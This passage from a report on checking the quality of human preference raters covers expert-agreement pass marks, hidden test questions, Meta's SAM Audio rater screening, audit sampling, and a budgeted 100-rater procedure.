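Fifty labels would easily rule out 100%, but the estimate would still have a standard error of about 7 points. If the estimate were 67% instead of 60%, the user's estimated attentiveness would fall from 100% to 59%. The developer can still rank users as long as A's advantage is the same for all of them, because everyone's estimated attentiveness changes by the same factor.

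### A pass mark for agreement with an expert

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse the most common form of expert check. An expert labels a random sample of a rater's comparisons, and the rater passes if enough of the answers match. In their model, a rater considers some share of the comparisons carefully, called the commitment level, and guesses on the rest. The chance of a match is

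(1 + c × commitment) / 2

The number c measures how clear-cut the comparisons are. It is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful rater picks the first output and q is the chance that the expert does. If all careful people choose the same output, c is 1, and commitment equals the rater's edge over guessing. If careful people are evenly split, c is 0, and a match with the expert carries no information about whether the rater was careful.

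The researchers prove that if c is known, no other test based on these matches beats a simple pass mark. In their example, a developer wants 95% commitment and penalises raters below 80%. The table shows roughly how many expert labels would keep the chances of failing the good rater and of passing the bad one each below 10%. It assumes that the expert and careful raters are equally likely to pick the more popular output.

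| Chance that a careful person picks the popular output | Matches at 95% commitment | Matches at 80% commitment | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 65 |
| 90% | 80.4% | 75.6% | 490 |
| 70% | 57.6% | 56.4% | 11,000 |

Real preference data contains many close calls. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 labels per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. Checking someone who makes 1,000 judgments a week could mean re-examining several hundred of them every week. The researchers point out that a company able to afford this could hire the experts to do the rating, and would then need a way to assess the experts.

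They prefer self-consistency checks, which need no expert and work on close calls if people's views are stable. However, the raters who favour longer responses could pass these checks easily. The pass mark assumes one value of c for everyone, so a careful rater whose group disagrees with the expert's group looks uncommitted unless the developer sets a separate mark for each group.

### Hidden test questions

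The top row of the table shows why hidden test questions are appealing. These are comparisons with settled answers that the developer mixes into ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good test question has a near-certain answer and looks like any other comparison, so raters treat it the same way. They recommend a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred, because raters can learn to recognise a smaller set.

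They find candidates with little effort by scoring all the comparisons with a reward model and keeping those on which it is most certain. They suggest that experts then remove any unsuitable ones. On most of the six datasets, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain.

The researchers tested the approach with 90 people on the recruitment site Prolific. Some of the hidden questions were real comparisons chosen this way, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they compared how accurately two groups rated the ordinary comparisons: people who got every hidden question right and people who missed at least one. The accuracy gap was larger when the hidden questions were real comparisons. An obvious instruction identifies people who aren't reading at all, but someone can follow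 it and still rate carelessly.

A reward model used to choose test questions may share people's errors, because it learned from them. If it favours length, the longer answer will be better in most of the comparisons it is most certain about. On a test containing only comparisons where the longer answer is better, the length-favouring raters would score 90% and the careful rater 80%, reversing their true order.

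A developer who suspects a particular cue can correct for this by choosing a set of questions in which the cue favours the wrong answer half the time. The length-favouring raters would then average 55%, while the careful rater would still average 80%. Fifty of these balanced questions would separate them more reliably than 200 random comparisons. But the 55% would understate the length-favouring raters' accuracy on ordinary work, where the longer answer is worse only 30% of the time.

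Questions with near-certain answers also show little about a rater's skill on difficult comparisons. A rater who passes them is probably paying attention but may still miss a subtle bug.

If passing earns a bonus, raters may save effort by aiming just above the pass mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how far the developer's results fall short of an ideal in which the developer can see raters' effort. With an all-or-nothing bonus, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked comparisons. If pay rises steadily with the score, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Four times as many checks would therefore cut the shortfall to a quarter when pay rises with the score, but only to slightly less than half with an all-or-nothing bonus.

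### Forty expert scores and 128 raters

Meta used a small set of expert-scored samples to choose raters for SAM Audio, a model that isolates a requested sound, such as a barking dog, from a recording. *SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts scored 40 samples and outside vendors had their raters score the same ones. The raters scored audio from 1 to 5 rather than choosing between two outputs.

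A statistical model related to Dawid–Skene estimated how each rater's scores differed from the true ones. It gave a range of plausible error patterns instead of a single estimate, to account for raters who had completed only some of the samples. The researchers then selected the 128 raters with the smallest expected deviation on the overall score.

The experts' exact role is unclear. The paper calls their scores ground truth, but also says that the researchers did not compare raters with the experts directly and used the expert scores as a spot check on whether raters were consistent and broadly agreed. *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (2025), an earlier Meta project, used expert scores more directly, hiring only raters whose scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the experts' on two relatively objective qualities.

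Forty items are enough for a first screen but too few to rank raters precisely. With 40 two-way comparisons, the measured accuracy of an 80% accurate rater would have a standard error of about 6 points. A test of that size would identify most people who click at random, but it would often fail to distinguish an 80% accurate rater from a 69% accurate one. Scores from 1 to 5 carry more information, so Meta's test was probably somewhat more precise.

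In *SAM Audio Judge*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also used agreement to filter their data. They collected three ratings per sample and kept only samples whose ratings differed by no more than one point, which left about 358 of roughly 410 hours of audio. This removes samples that people found hard to judge, but keeps those that all three raters misjudged in the same way. For their model evaluations, Shi and colleagues describe further checks in which trusted raters reviewed a sample of other people's work.

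### Random, disputed and unanimous comparisons

Expert labels help compare two raters only where the raters disagree, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The careful rater and a length-favouring one disagree on 38.6% of comparisons, so about 77 expert labels on those comparisons would be as informative as 200 on random ones.

Disputes are a poor guide to overall quality, however. Suppose a bandit has replaced the careful rater, leaving only the three length-favouring ones.

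| Vote | Share of comparisons | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 67% | 77% |
| Two to one | 33% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 71% |

If a developer measured the majority's accuracy by the mixed reward's rule, with experts labelling only the split votes, the estimate would be 87%. This is too high because the rule counts every unanimous error as a correct answer. Labelling more split votes would make the developer more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

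Fifty expert labels on comparisons where the raters were unanimous would expose the problem, because about 12 of them would contradict the raters. If the raters made independent errors and were as accurate as their agreement suggests, only about one such sample in a hundred would contain two or more contradictions.

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy and can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. To combine it with the other labels, the developer can estimate accuracy separately for unanimous and split votes, then weight each estimate by that group's share of all comparisons, as in the table.

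### A procedure for 100 raters

This plan covers 40,000 comparisons that have correct answers, delivered in eight weekly batches of 5,000. It assumes that a rater's judgment costs $3 and an expert label costs $30, which pays for two experts to judge separately and settle their differences. The prices and cut-offs are illustrative, and a developer should adjust them according to how much harm a wrong label would do.

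1. **Settle the standard.** Have the experts label 50 randomly chosen comparisons. If they can't settle more than five of them, stop and rewrite the guidelines, or treat the question as one of taste and don't score raters for accuracy.

2. **Run a pilot.** Have all 100 raters judge those 50 comparisons, with the order of the outputs shuffled separately for each person. Set aside anyone with 30 or fewer correct, ask how they understood the instructions, and retest them on new comparisons. This cut-off catches about 94% of people who guess and almost nobody who is 80% accurate. It also catches about 11% of people who are 69% accurate. Check whether the people set aside come mainly from one group.

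3. **Test whether agreement tracks accuracy.** Measure each rater's agreement with the others on half the pilot comparisons and their accuracy on the other half. If the correlation across raters is below 0.2, don't select by agreement. The raters may share errors, or they may be so similar in accuracy that selection isn't worth paying for. Read every comparison that most raters got wrong and look for a common cue.

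4. **Prepare 80 hidden test questions.** Choose comparisons on which the experts are certain, and make the suspected cue point to the wrong answer in half of them. Give each rater five a week, and replace any that raters may have passed on to one another.

5. **Assign the work.** Send a random tenth of each batch to three raters and the rest to one. Use Thompson sampling to favour raters with good results on hidden questions and expert-labelled comparisons, and add agreement only if it passed step 3. Give everyone between 20 and 150 comparisons a week, so that nobody disappears after a bad start and no one person dominates the data.

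6. **Audit every week.** From the comparisons with three judgments, have the experts label 25 at random, 25 with split votes and 25 with unanimous votes. After eight weeks, the 200 random labels would estimate an accuracy of 85% to within about 5 points either way.

7. **Apply the stopping rules**, which the developer should fix before the work starts:
   - Pause a rater after six mistakes on hidden questions, and end the contract if they fail again after retraining. Someone who clicks at random will usually reach six within three weeks.
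   - Stop using agreement if the experts contradict four or more of the 50 unanimous votes from any two weeks. This would happen about 2% of the time if 2% of unanimous votes were wrong, and 75% of the time if 10% were.
   - Pause the whole project if even the top of the 95% interval for accuracy on the random sample falls below the developer's target.
   - Halve the number of unanimous votes the experts check if they contradict no more than two of the first 100. Return to the full number whenever the guidelines, the raters or the AI model change.

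| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot judgments | 5,000 | $15,000 |
| One judgment on each comparison | 40,000 | $120,000 |
| Two more judgments on a tenth of them | 8,000 | $24,000 |
| Answers to hidden questions | 4,000 | $12,000 |
| Expert labels (50 for the pilot, 80 for hidden questions, 600 for audits) | 730 | $21,900 |
| Total | | $192,900 |

Checking quality takes 38% of this budget, and the experts account for 11%. The pilot and hidden questions cost $270 per rater, whether the rater judges 50 comparisons or 1,000. For a project of 10,000 comparisons, screening 100 raters would cost $27,000, almost as much as the $30,000 for the judgments. Hiring 25 raters instead would reduce the screening cost to $6,750.
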